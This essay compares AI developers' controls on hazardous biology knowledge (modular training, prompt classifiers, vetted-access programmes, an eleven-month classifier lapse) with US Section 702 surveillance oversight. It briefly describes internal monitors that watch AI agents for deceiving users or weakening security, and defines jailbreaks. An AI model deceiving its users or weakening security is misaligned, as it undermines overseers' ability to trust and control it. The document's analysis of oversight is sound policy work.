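With the three methods that put knowledge in a detachable part, the effect of a theft depends on which copy the thief takes. A developer that serves approved virologists has to keep the complete model running, but it could do so on separate, better-protected servers and run only the reduced model for the public. A developer that releases its weights can delete the detachable part first, so it doesn't have to trust the people who download the rest. Neither option is available with Token Inoculation, which has no detachable part.

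### How close is this to masking?

These methods, like masking, give most people a restricted version and let an approved person get more. In both cases, whoever runs the system still has the full information, whether that is NSA analysts with access to the original email or the developer's own staff.

Unmasking is much more precise, though. An official who asks for one American's name receives that name, and the others in the report can stay masked, but a vaccine researcher with one question about a viral protein would get the entire virology module. Developers could build narrower modules, and Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 at once in their experiment with children's stories. The model could still separate the topics, but removal became somewhat less effective as the number of modules rose, probably because each had less text to learn from.

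Masking was designed for personal information, but modules suit personal information poorly. A developer cannot add a module for each patient whose record turns up in a web crawl, and few users would have a good reason to ask for one. Filtering those records out makes more sense. Roland and colleagues mention a related method that isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects, which would suit names better, but they note that its developers tested it at only one model size.

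Masking an American's identity fails if readers can work out who the person is. Similarly, a model might infer some of the virology it lacks, whether its virology module was removed or its training data was filtered. Roland and colleagues accept that some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. A reader of their forum post asked whether GRAM would still help once models can infer missing knowledge or continue learning after release. One reply was that an attacker would have to supply a great deal of virology, which the developer of a closed model could notice and block. Developers of open-weight models don't have that defence.

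A masked report also shows that something is missing, because an official who sees "USP1" knows there is a name to request. A model without its virology module might refuse a question or give a confident wrong answer, and the user would not know that a better-informed version existed. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, so they do not show whether a refusal or a wrong answer is more likely. A developer could train the reduced model to recognize virology questions and direct the user to an application for access, but the developer would then have to decide whom to approve.

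### Evidence from the largest models

None of these four studies tested a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had not tried GRAM at that scale or used it in any production version of its Claude models, and that it was not sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues expect putting GRAM into a commercial training system to take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included modular training among methods that "may be promising" for making such models safer.

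Every commercial developer trains its models to follow instructions, but it is not known whether doing this to a GRAM model would strengthen or weaken the separation. Jin and colleagues' experiments partly answer the question for removable experts. With the experts in place during instruction training, the reduced model's score on hazardous biology still rose by about 8 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model.

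The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and by that measure removal improved as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A frontier model without its virology module could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a small model that has one.

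## What would limits on searching mean when the public uses the model?

Even without removable modules, a developer can control access from outside the model. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which the company restricts, are two configurations of the same model. The weights presumably contain knowledge of virology in both configurations, and separate software controls who can use it.

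So a prompt is the closest thing the public has to an agency query. But a developer's own staff can also search the training corpus, and their searches are much more like the FBI's.

### Staff who search the corpus

An engineer who searches the corpus for the patient's name is doing almost the same thing as an FBI agent who searches for the Ohio woman's name. In both cases, the search finds individual records that the searcher can read. AI developers have published little about which employees may run such searches, what tools they use, or whether anyone checks the logs.

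More is publicly known about where the data comes from. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists web crawling, the company's own products, licensing, human annotators and model-generated text. Limits on staff access would protect little of the crawled data, since outsiders can often get the same pages. Leon, who didn't work for any of the companies that train on Common Crawl, found thousands of live passwords in it. The limits matter more for data from the company's own products. When someone describes an illness to a chatbot, the conversation is private in the way the Ohio woman's email was, and few other copies are likely to exist.

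Several agency rules would carry over with hardly any change:

- Only trained employees with a work-related reason may open the material.
- The system records everyone who does.
- A search leaves out the most sensitive collections unless the employee deliberately includes them.
- Someone regularly checks the logged searches, including those made with menus and filters.

These rules work because the searcher is a known employee whom the company can train, question and dismiss. The query standard would require a search to be likely to help with a defined task, such as answering a deletion request or measuring how much a filter missed, rather than likely to find foreign intelligence. Neither standard would allow an employee to look up a neighbour. A developer could also apply the rule to every named person, which would avoid the FBI's old complaint that agents had to work out people's nationality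 first.

Filtering can gather hazardous content in one place, a problem that the agencies' rules on searching barely address. In the raw crawl, the virology protocol is one page among billions. Once a classifier has run, the developer may have a file of such protocols from all over the web, with a score for each, and unlearning requires a similar file as its forget set. That file would be much more useful to a thief than the crawl, so the developer should guard it more closely. The NSA's compliance systems had the same weakness when they kept messages that the agency should have destroyed.

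Anthropic's plan for monitoring its staff is in some ways broader than the FBI's audits. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's aim of "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic has not achieved this yet, and the plan would cover improper corpus searches only if the company counts searching the corpus as critical work.

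An engineer might also ask an AI agent to do the searching. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Models screen logged sessions and pass the most worrying to researchers, who read about 50 a week, according to thezvi. The monitors look mainly for misconduct by the agent, such as deceiving its user or weakening security, so they might not flag an agent that looked up a former partner at an employee's request.

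### What happens to a prompt

For the public, the main control is a classifier that screens prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built one. Staff write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, to separate permitted biology from restricted biology. They ask experts to comment, then use the rules to produce examples for training a small model. If that model detects a restricted request or a harmful answer, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology. Users can see when this happens, but they might not notice a missing module.

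Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary too wide, so the classifier also catches requests that are very likely harmless. When Fable 5 launched, the classifier diverted almost every biology question to the weaker model. An update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. A patient can now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, and a student can ask how cells divide. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

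The 85% figure measures the reduction in inconvenience. It doesn't show how well the classifier catches harmful research, since a classifier that never fired would reduce diversions by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a detection rate.

The FBI's query standard depends on why an agent wants to search, so the same name could be a proper search term for one purpose and an improper one for another. A classifier mostly judges what the request contains. That is enough for child abuse imagery, since hardly any user could have an acceptable reason to upload it. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the NCMEC tipline in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against known images. Content alone is often not enough to judge a request for the virology protocol, because a vaccine developer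 and an attacker could send the same question, word for word.

Developers therefore also look at what an account does over time, which means keeping the conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic requires all prompts and answers for models of this class to be kept for 30 days. This requirement overrides earlier agreements not to keep any data from some business customers. Thirty days is short compared with the agencies' five years, and Anthropic says it will not train new models on the data. But a hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and the hospital may have chosen its contract to keep those records off other companies' servers. The developer has collected more sensitive content to enforce its limits on hazardous content, and it needs minimization rules for that sensitive content too.

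Monitoring also produces mistakes, and banned users can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. As with unmasking requests, the rate alone does not show how good the decisions were.

### Wider access for people the developer has vetted

Blocking most virology and hacking questions also blocks the people who defend against viruses and hackers. Anthropic runs programmes that restore access for some of them.

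Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access, depending on their work. Every tier covers the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and will cover later ones. The classifiers block less for approved users than for the public. The programme replaced a smaller version. For the previous six months, a separate scheme, Project Glasswing, had also given Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software.

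The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biology. Anthropic says it gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biological work. A vaccine researcher whose questions Fable 5 sends to a weaker model could apply to use Mythos instead.

In these programmes, a vetted researcher gets standing permission, much like an analyst whom the NSA has trained and admitted to a database. Unmasking is a poor comparison, because an official has to justify each request to reveal a name. The NSA analyst still needs a proper reason for each search, and a developer could ask the same of its vetted users. The tiers at least let the developer avoid giving everyone the widest access.

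Vetting is probably easier in cybersecurity than in biology. A security company can often show that it owns the network it wants to test, or has the owner's permission. A virologist can show that they have a job, a laboratory and a grant, but this shows only that the work is professional.

### What would a written reason prove?

Since 2024, an FBI agent has had to write down a reason before searching intelligence data for information about an American. A developer could similarly ask users to write down a reason before the model answers their questions about virology.

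A public AI model has too many users for staff to review the reason for every prompt. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in its 2025 reporting year, and its staff could review every logged search. More than a billion people now use AI models. Suppose, using invented figures, that only a million of them want to ask about virology and that a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a written reason. Checking each person once would take about 170,000 hours, or some 90 full-time reviewers for a year. Checking every prompt for a year, at ten prompts a week each, would take more than 500 times as long. The developer might therefore be able to approve each user, but not each prompt. It could have an AI model read the reasons, but would still have to decide whether to believe them.

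Deciding whether to believe a user's stated reason is the harder problem. An FBI reviewer can compare an agent's reason with the case file, and an agent who gives a false one can lose access, a promotion or the job. A developer usually has only the user's own account of the work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how little such an account can establish. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. All the users had got around the company's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reported that the company could not determine whether the scientists intended harm.

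One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread better or evade immunity. Such work can help in designing vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the research was civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated partly because of that mismatch. The scientific case for the work would have read the same if the applicants had left out the institute.

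A grant application is a written justification, and a much longer one than any FBI agent has to produce. In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a full application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic points out that knowing which genes weaken a virus is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen their effect. The case also shows that fluent, technically sound reasons are now easy to produce. A developer that asked users for reasons would get good ones from everybody, and its own model might have written many of them.

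The statements can also mislead even when they are sincere. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Nobody had told most of them the programme's purpose, so they believed they were doing basic or defensive work and could have honestly written that on a form.

The two remaining kinds of evidence were an account's behaviour and its location. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, in what looked like a credible institutional setting. The classifiers restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the last two cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons and these users were professionals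 working on new compounds, largely with medical aims. Anthropic eventually banned them for using Claude from an unsupported country, which it could establish but which is weak evidence of their purpose. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that in highly technical subjects "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first claim well, but the second needs more caution because Anthropic runs such a programme and outsiders cannot check anonymous cases. The cases are also partly evidence against such programmes, since several of these scientists apparently had real posts and state funding, and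 checking their credentials might have confirmed everything they claimed. Vetting would have kept them out only if Anthropic had also judged their governments or institutions untrustworthy.

A written reason still has some use inside a vetted programme, because the developer can compare it with later activity and can remove anyone whose reason was false. This works only if removal lasts. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the chikungunya research, the operator of the service behind them was back within days.

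### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Meanwhile, Anthropic had mistakenly been giving far more people unscreened access. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lapse, which the company disclosed on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. That is roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and one day's total is more than 50 times the number of search terms the FBI used for Americans in a year. Most of the exchanges were presumably harmless, but the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations,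 with little to limit what they asked except their own intentions.

The cause was a software setting, or "flag", meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the classifiers' normal recording of suspicious traffic. If only the blocking had failed, a backlog of alerts might have revealed the problem. Instead there were no alerts, and the platforms looked normal. Similarly, searches made with the FBI's filtering tool escaped both the approval rules and the count.

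Anthropic also could not rely on knowing the contractors, because outside vendors had vetted them. The company admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of its two levels of chemical and biological threat. It thinks that before April 2026 someone with harmful aims could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The FBI made a comparable mistake when it gave private contractors access to raw FISA information, although it did so deliberately and far fewer people were involved.

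*Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, states that Anthropic discovered the problem only in April 2026. The classifiers had recorded nothing, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test a model.

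These numbers are small for 133 million exchanges, so widespread misuse is unlikely. They are weaker evidence about a single careful person. Sonnet 5 may have missed some transcripts, as any filter does. "Red-teaming" is again a stated purpose, which explains why a contractor asked a dangerous question, but the transcript cannot show what the contractor did with the answer.

thezvi notes that, along with the disclosure, the August report raised February's risk rating from "very low" to "low". That month, Anthropic also announced that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weakened safeguards. It was responding to separate security incidents during model testing, but starting an agent with the wrong setting is much the same kind of error as the one disclosed. A simpler check would have been to send a few known harmful prompts through every platform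 each week and see whether anything blocked them.

The late review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as a strict limit on sensitive content might require, about ten months of the evidence would have been gone when the review began.

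## Who decides what counts as hazardous, and how do such definitions spread?

A classifier can only apply a definition that someone has written. Anthropic's own staff wrote the rules that separate permitted biology from restricted biology. Intelligence agencies also need a definition, because an analyst cannot decide whether to keep the Ohio woman's email without knowing what counts as foreign intelligence. Congress wrote that definition and broadened it in 2024.

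### How drug trafficking became foreign intelligence

Lawfare, discussing court opinions from 2018 to 2020, observed that the categories of intelligence the government sought under Section 702 had not changed materially since 2008. The April 2024 law then added the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths. In *Crenshaw, Houlahan on the FISC's Authorization of the Counternarcotics Certification*, the amendment's sponsors, two members of Congress from different parties, welcomed the court's eventual approval of the new collection. The American Prospect pointed out that the public learned of it from four lines in a 44-page statistical report.

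The amendment added drug trafficking to the definition without the condition that applies to terrorism, sabotage, weapons proliferation and spying, which count as threats only when a foreign power or its agent is behind them.

The same definition governs what the agencies may keep, search for and share. Suppose the supplier also sells pill presses, and the Ohio woman asks the price of one. Before the change, an analyst would have needed evidence of a crime, or some link to national defence or foreign affairs, to keep her email. Now the email counts as foreign intelligence if the government needs it to protect the country against international drug trafficking, and the NSA may then keep it with no fixed limit. This applies even if the NSA was collecting the supplier's messages for another reason, such as weapons proliferation, because the government also uses the full new definition under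 its older certifications.

The 2024 law also required procedures that let the agencies vet every foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. This widened the use of the database, because the NSA can search for a traveller without any reason to expect foreign intelligence, but it left the definition unchanged. The FISC appointed outside lawyers to advise it on the change, and ODNI (2025) reported that the court upheld the vetting rules in September 2024. The following year's procedures narrowed one of the grounds for sharing what these searches reveal about Americans, so that "significant foreign intelligence" now qualifies only if it is necessary to protect against international terrorism or drug trafficking.

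Software can also introduce a broader definition. One NSA system searched Section 702 messages for identifiers that analysts had targeted under Executive Order 12333, which defines foreign intelligence to include information about the activities of "foreign persons" in general. The government conceded that this was broader than FISA's definition, but argued that internal policies kept the NSA's practice within FISA's limits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not think the evidence fully supported that argument, and in March 2025 it ordered the government to provide more evidence.

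### What the court refused to approve

A month earlier, on 20 February, the court had refused the first certification for drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter "necessary to" test for information about Americans. The government replied that the procedures already included the test, because they adopted FISA's definition, which contains those words, and that staff knew how to apply it. The judge wanted the test written into the procedures, along with practical guidance on using it.

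The judge worried most about the amount of irrelevant material. Analysts could target fairly minor figures in the drug trade, who would discuss many other things, so it was "virtually guaranteed" that many of the collected messages would contain no foreign intelligence. An unclear test matters more when an agency holds more of that material about Americans.

The court also found a gap in the rules on sharing evidence of crimes. The FBI may not search this collection for its own investigations, but the NSA and CIA may send the FBI evidence of drug offences. To prevent the collection from becoming a tool of "ordinary crime control", the government had proposed that a senior official approve some of these disclosures in writing. The proposal left out crimes involving the drugs that the certification covered, such as cocaine, and the judge suggested including those crimes.

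The same judge had approved similar wording for the older certifications in September 2024 and approved it again on 18 March 2025. Under those certifications, the information the NSA expected to get from a target had to concern a foreign government, a terrorist group or another specified subject, so analysts were less likely to collect Americans' irrelevant messages. Wording that is clear enough for a narrow collection may therefore be too vague for a broad one. The phrase "harmful biology" might be precise enough for a developer sorting a few hundred papers by hand, but not for one filtering trillions of tokens.

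The government amended the procedures and won the court's approval within seven weeks of the refusal, so outside review of how agencies apply a definition need not cause long delays. But the review was limited, since Congress had already decided that drug trafficking belonged in the definition, and the court accepted the government's broad reading of which activities counted when it chose targets. When ODNI (2025) announced the release of the opinions that August, it described the grounds for the refusal as "narrow". The published text also leaves out much of the description of the activities that count, so outsiders can read the legal test without learning everything it covers.

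### Who writes the categories for training data?

No legislature has written a general definition of hazardous text for AI training. Developers mostly write their own, which is why Anthropic has tested a filter for weapons text while Reflection AI described none. Each company can change its categories without outside approval.

Researchers who write tests also shape the definition. Several of the experiments on filtering and unlearning measured success by how badly a model did on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. If developers adjust their methods until a model fails such a test, the people who chose the questions have in effect decided what to remove. Public tests tend to cover "proxy" knowledge because the most dangerous questions are unsafe to publish. A filter can therefore succeed by the test's measure and still miss dangerous material that the test doesn't cover.

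Governments define some categories directly. They outlaw child abuse imagery, and many keep lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins to control who may handle them. A developer can use a list of organisms as a useful start for a filter, but must still work out which sentences about those organisms are dangerous.

Biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by risk, much as laboratories are graded by biosafety level. Most data would stay open, and only approved users could access the riskiest. This avoids having to label all data either "safe" or "hazardous". Grading should work best for genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, which come with labels such as the name of the virus. The narrow and broad filters that Maiwald and colleagues tested on protein models resemble such grades. Someone would still have to assign the grades and revise them as models improve, and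 raising a dataset's grade would not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### One flu paper

Suppose a laboratory tests thousands of mutations in a flu virus and publishes a paper listing the ones that help the virus escape the antibodies of vaccinated people. Vaccine makers want that list to prepare for strains that may spread next. An attacker might use it to choose which mutations to combine. An AI developer could write a rule for filtering such papers from training data in several ways.

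| What the rule removes | Effect on the flu paper | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text about listed viruses | Removes it if flu is on the list | Also removes advice on flu vaccination and hospital care |
| Methods for altering viruses | Removes the methods section | Laboratories use many of the same methods to make vaccines |
| Findings that a mutation makes a virus more dangerous | Removes the results | Also removes warnings that such a mutation is spreading |
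| Text written to help someone cause harm | Keeps all of it | An attacker can use a paper written for vaccine makers |

FISA's two tests illustrate the choice between a broad and a narrow definition. A filter that removes everything that "relates to" dangerous viruses will take out a great deal of ordinary medicine, as a keyword screen does. A filter that removes only what is "necessary to" an attack would keep the vaccination advice, but someone would have to judge how much an attacker needs each document. The flu paper on its own might be of little use to an attacker, but much more useful alongside two others. A broad definition lets an intelligence agency keep more messages, whereas it makes a developer delete more text.

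Neither test gives a clear answer for the flu paper. A stated test with practical guidance, which the FISC asked for, would at least let two reviewers reach the same answer. The guidance could include borderline documents like this one, with the decision on each and the reason for it.

### Could a censor use the same filter?

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe can also serve censorship. A keyword list can remove text about a massacre from the training data as easily as text about a pathogen, and a good classifier can remove a point of view. Few organisations have the computing power and expertise to filter a corpus and train a large model on what remains, but filtering is harder to get around than other controls. A "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, can only bring out what the model has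 learned.

China provides the best-documented example. In August 2023, its internet regulator issued rules that require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and prohibit content "harming the nation's image". Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies start by filtering "problematic" information out of their training data and compiling a list of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" that reflects what party leaders consider safe for training.

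This is good evidence that companies filter for political reasons, but it does not show how much the filtering keeps their models from learning. The *Financial Times* journalists also watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Training had evidently not prevented the model from writing the criticism, and a separate check on its answers probably removed it.

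Censorship can also reach models whose developers never chose it. Ball and Hackemann describe studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Much of the available text in that script has already passed through the Chinese government's controls, so the developers imported the censorship with their training data. Companies might also spread one country's rules deliberately. A developer that wants to sell in a country with strict rules may find it cheaper to apply them to all users than to train separate versions.

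Supporters of hazard filtering can reply that a safety filter differs from a censor's if its category is narrow, its criteria are public and a legitimate authority has set them. A filter for laboratory steps that make a virus spread more easily removes no political opinion, and it can keep the history of the Soviet weapons programme, news about outbreaks, and arguments over whether governments should fund risky research. Refusing to build such a filter would also do little to stop a government determined to censor, which can use a crude word list or, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, ban foreign models. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because they think models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists.

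But the Chinese rules are public too and come from a regulator with legal powers, so publication and legal authority are not enough to distinguish safety from censorship. The breadth of the category matters more, because "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any criticism. It also matters whether an independent body can reject the rules for applying a category, as the FISC did in February 2025.

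Developers' own hazard categories may be narrow, but they usually lack that independent check. Ball and Hackemann would call a use of alignment methods "misuse" if it violated internationally recognized human rights, or if it served a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions. A weapons filter that protects the public would probably not count as misuse under either test. Still, users can rarely see or challenge such a filter, so they have to trust the developer's account of what it removes. Publishing every detail could help attackers find the most dangerous material, but a developer could publish the general rule, the amount of text removed and examples of borderline text that it kept.

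A narrow category may also grow. Congress made drug trafficking a foreign intelligence subject through an ordinary act, for a reason few people would dispute. A developer with a working weapons filter could add recipes for illegal drugs, then hacking techniques, then medical claims that a government considers false. Each addition might need only another classifier. Requiring a separate public justification for each addition would make the growth easier to notice but would not prevent it.

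### Mistakes that nobody notices

If the NSA wrongly keeps the Ohio woman's email, it remains a separate record that the agency can purge when someone discovers the mistake. The purge may miss some copies, and it cannot undo the harm if someone has already misused what they read. If a developer wrongly removes the flu paper, everyone who uses the model loses whatever it would have learned from the paper. A doctor who gets a vague answer about vaccine escape will probably assume that the model is weak at virology, and the paper's author is unlikely to find out that the paper was removed.

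The developer can restore the knowledge by training the model further on the paper, or a user can supply the paper in a prompt. But someone first has to notice that the knowledge is missing, and the developer needs a record of what the filter removed. With an open-weight model, failing to remove hazardous material is harder to correct than wrongly removing a paper, because the developer can release an improved version but cannot recall the copies that contain hazardous knowledge. This is a reason to accept more wrongful removals in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

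People can detect political bias in a model's Simplified Chinese answers by asking the same question in another language. That comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes in a virology filter that works in every language, so an outsider would have to compare the model with another developer's. If developers shared one filter, as some researchers recommend for weapons material, the same mistake could appear in all their models. They could guard against this by training a small model without the filter and having working virologists compare its answers with those of a filtered model of the same size.

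## Who could check how a developer handles its training data?

A developer could ask virologists to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, dislike the results and publish nothing. An outsider could catch this only if someone told them about the comparison and let them see the data behind it. The intelligence agencies have worked under outside checks of this kind for years, with mixed success.

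### Why some checks on the agencies worked

The FBI's searches became much easier to check once its overseers could see every logged search. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the older method, in which Justice Department lawyers reviewed some of the FBI's field offices each year and generally looked at 90 days of searches. They gave priority to the large offices, so they reached some small ones only every four years. Weekly audits now cover the whole bureau, and each log entry shows the search term, the date, the analyst and the written reason for the search.

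Good logs also reveal trends. The FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious organisations and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase may have an innocent explanation, but nobody would know to ask for one if the FBI did not mark these searches.

The duty to report every known breach matters because an agency is a poor judge of how serious its own mistakes are. The NSA counted the domestic emails in its upstream collection only after the government had told the FISC about the bundles. The count showed that the issue the government had disclosed as a technical one was also a constitutional problem.

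The court could then refuse its approval. According to PCLOB, the court has often made the government amend procedures, report on compliance or supply more information. The government has to comply because its permission expires every year. The current permission runs until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). If Congress has not restored Section 702 by then, the court will have no new yearly procedures to review.

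Published opinions let people who distrust the government examine the court's reasoning. Most of what critics know about the FBI's improper searches comes from these opinions. ODNI has also published yearly statistics since 2014, and it corrects old figures when later audits change them.

### What the overseers missed

The court depends heavily on what the government tells it. The filtering tool that let FBI agents pick an American from a menu had been in the FBI's system since 2014, but the Justice Department did not question it until August 2024, during a review of a field office. During those ten years, auditors would not have found these searches even if they had checked every log entry.

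PCLOB's staff think the harm was probably small, because the tool nearly always returned messages that the agent's first search had already found. The Justice Department also thought most of the searches would have met the standard. Both judgements are plausible, but the FBI kept no record that would let anyone test them.

The court also hears mostly from the government. Since 2024 the law has required it to appoint at least one outside adviser for each yearly renewal, which is an improvement. Goitein objects that the same law limited the issues these advisers may address and favoured former government personnel for the job. In other kinds of cases, the court often hears only from the government. Its opinions can help only if they are published, and its March 2026 opinion on filtering tools is still secret.

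### Lost staff and an almost empty board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to have five members. President Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of the Democrats removed, explained in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business.

LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled their removal illegal in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court then suspended the ruling while the government appealed (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The dispute was still in court in November 2026 (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

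The staff continue to publish reports under a policy that the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The board never voted on their April 2026 report on Section 702. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed it as the work of one member, and one called it "a BethCLOB report". That dismissal seems too quick, since much of the report rests on records that other overseers have examined. In a later report, summarized on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, the staff also criticized the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking rigour and clarity. But a staff report doesn't show where a Democratic member would have disagreed, and dissents are a large part of the reason for having members from both parties.

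The FBI has closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which the attorney general created in 2020. The Independent reported that the bureau's inspection division took over the office's duties. According to Gizmodo's *FBI Director Kash Patel Abruptly Closes Internal Watchdog Office Overseeing Surveillance Compliance*, the office's head had been trying to expand its work, but hiring freezes prevented it.

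This loss was smaller than the headlines suggested. PCLOB says the team kept its function and its seven auditors and now reviews every recorded search for an American instead of a sample. At the 2025 rate, that is about 140 search terms a week, or 20 for each auditor, which looks manageable. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) had also found that the team partly duplicated the Justice Department's audits. It matters more whether auditors inside the inspection division will be as willing to embarrass the FBI's leaders as a separate office was, and that can't be judged from staffing figures.

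ODNI has lost far more people. It had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by that August, when Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported a plan to cut staff to 1,300. In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% reduction. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a fifth round of dismissals was under way.

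The new director, Jay Clayton, has begun asking some of the dismissed employees to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). The staffing figures cover the whole office, so they do not show how many of the people who check Section 702 have left. Still, the office concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to build near-real-time monitoring of its searches within a year, and a shrinking office is in a poor position to help.

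### What AI developers disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train any new general-purpose model they offer in Europe. Developers have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers list their main datasets, the names of their web crawlers and the domains they scraped most heavily. Large companies list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

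The summary would do little to help the patient whose scan was on a web page. A small clinic's site would probably fall in the other 90%, and a list of domains does not identify individual pages. The template also covers how the developer removed illegal content, but the virology protocol is legal, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning a weapons filter.

The Commission can also ask for the technical documentation that developers must keep, which covers where their data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from keeping it unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever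 is higher.

These powers make the Commission the closest thing AI developers have to the FISC. Unlike the FISC, though, the Commission does not have to approve a filter before training starts or renew its approval every year. By the time it objects, the developer may have spent heavily on the model or released weights that nobody can recall.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. Developers must state whether the datasets contain personal information and whether they cleaned the data, and if so, why. A developer could probably meet the last requirement by writing "We removed harmful content to improve safety," without disclosing how much the filter removed.

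Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition is narrow, covering events such as a theft of weights that leads to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A filter that had failed unnoticed for a year would not count unless such an event followed. The agencies have to report even breaches that harmed nobody, which helps their overseers find a faulty system early.

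| Source of information | Who can read it | What it would reveal about a virology filter |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | Possibly nothing, because virology papers are legal |
| EU technical documentation | The Commission, on request | How the developer filtered its data, in the developer's own account |
| California summary | Anyone | That the developer cleaned the data, and its general purpose |
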